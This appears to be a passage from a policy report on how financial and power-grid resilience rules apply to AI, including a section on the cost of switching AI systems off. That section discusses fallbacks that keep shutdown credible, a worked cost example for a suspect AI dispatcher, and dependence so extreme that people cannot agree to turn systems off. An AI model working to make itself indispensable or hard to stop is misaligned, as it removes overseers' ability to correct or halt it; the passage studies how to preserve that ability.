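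The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025. According to Shelby, it fully covers AI systems that support a financial service. Firms must test the systems behind critical functions every year, report major incidents, and plan how to leave the suppliers those functions depend on. By July 2026, the European authorities had designated 19 technology suppliers for direct oversight, according to National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System*.

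In the UK, financial firms covered by the operational-resilience rules must set a maximum tolerable disruption for each important service and show that they can stay within that limit in severe but plausible conditions. The transition period ended in March 2025. The FCA has said that these rules cover AI like any other technology.

A separate UK regime applies directly to suppliers. The Treasury can designate suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system as "critical third parties", and regulators can then gather information from them, assess their resilience and enforce rules. The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* announced the designation of Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle from 13 July 2026. Wraight (2026) reported in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as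 critical third parties* that BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 followed on 17 November.

Oversight covers only the services that matter to the whole financial sector, and banks remain responsible for their own arrangements. Parliament's Treasury Committee had asked the government to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell access to AI models through their clouds, but specialist developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic are not among the nine designated providers.

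Other parts of the regime are unfinished. Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* says firms must report more about their suppliers from 2027, which could help regulators spot shared dependencies that no single bank can see. The regulators are still asking who should pay for the oversight, with replies due by 19 January 2027, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026).

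Power grid rules address AI less directly. NERC's North American standards require operators to keep and test recovery plans for important computer systems, whether or not those systems contain AI. Perez found no continuity law, including these standards, that requires an operator to be able to run its service without AI. In the EU, AI used as a safety component in electricity supply counts as high-risk under the AI Act, but lawmakers have postponed the main duties for these systems from August 2026 to December 2027.

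Other grid rules apply to AI as a user of electricity. A 2025 Texas law requires large new electricity users, including data centres, to be able to cut their demand in a grid emergency. This lets the operator shed load in an orderly way. The law does not address data centres that disconnect on their own, as those in Virginia did, so NERC's recommendations on large loads matter too.

### The cost of switching AI off

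Fallbacks also make it easier to stop an AI system that has become dangerous. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that an organisation may keep the legal authority and technical means to disable a system, yet find this very hard to do because it has no workable alternative.

Operators can stop a suspect AI component on weaker evidence if they have another way to run the system. As a rough example, suppose they suspect that an AI dispatcher has a fault that could cause a blackout costing £1 billion. If nobody can run the grid without the dispatcher, and stopping it would cost £200 million, then stopping is worthwhile only when the chance of a blackout exceeds 20 per cent. If trained staff and a simpler program could take over at a cost of £10 million, stopping is worthwhile above 1 per cent. Without that fallback, operators have to wait for strong evidence, and by then the blackout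 may have begun.

Gruetzemacher applies this reasoning to whole societies. Leaders are more likely to order a drastic shutdown if they know that food, medicine and power will remain available, so preparing for a shutdown makes it a more credible option. Gruetzemacher also counts extreme dependence as a loss of control in itself if people can no longer agree to switch the systems off. These arguments concern catastrophes that have not happened, but the dispatcher faces the same kind of calculation.

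Lawmakers have given little attention to the harm that stopping an AI system could cause. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments in several countries and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, and Perez found only one other proposal that considered such harm.

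Making AI easy to stop also makes it easier to stop by mistake or out of malice. A good fallback limits the harm from such stops too. Operators also need a plan for restarting. In June 2026, Anthropic restored its two models in stages, after training a filter against the weakness the government had cited. A hospital returning to its forecasting model after a week on paper would first have to enter that week's records, or the model would base its forecasts on week-old data.
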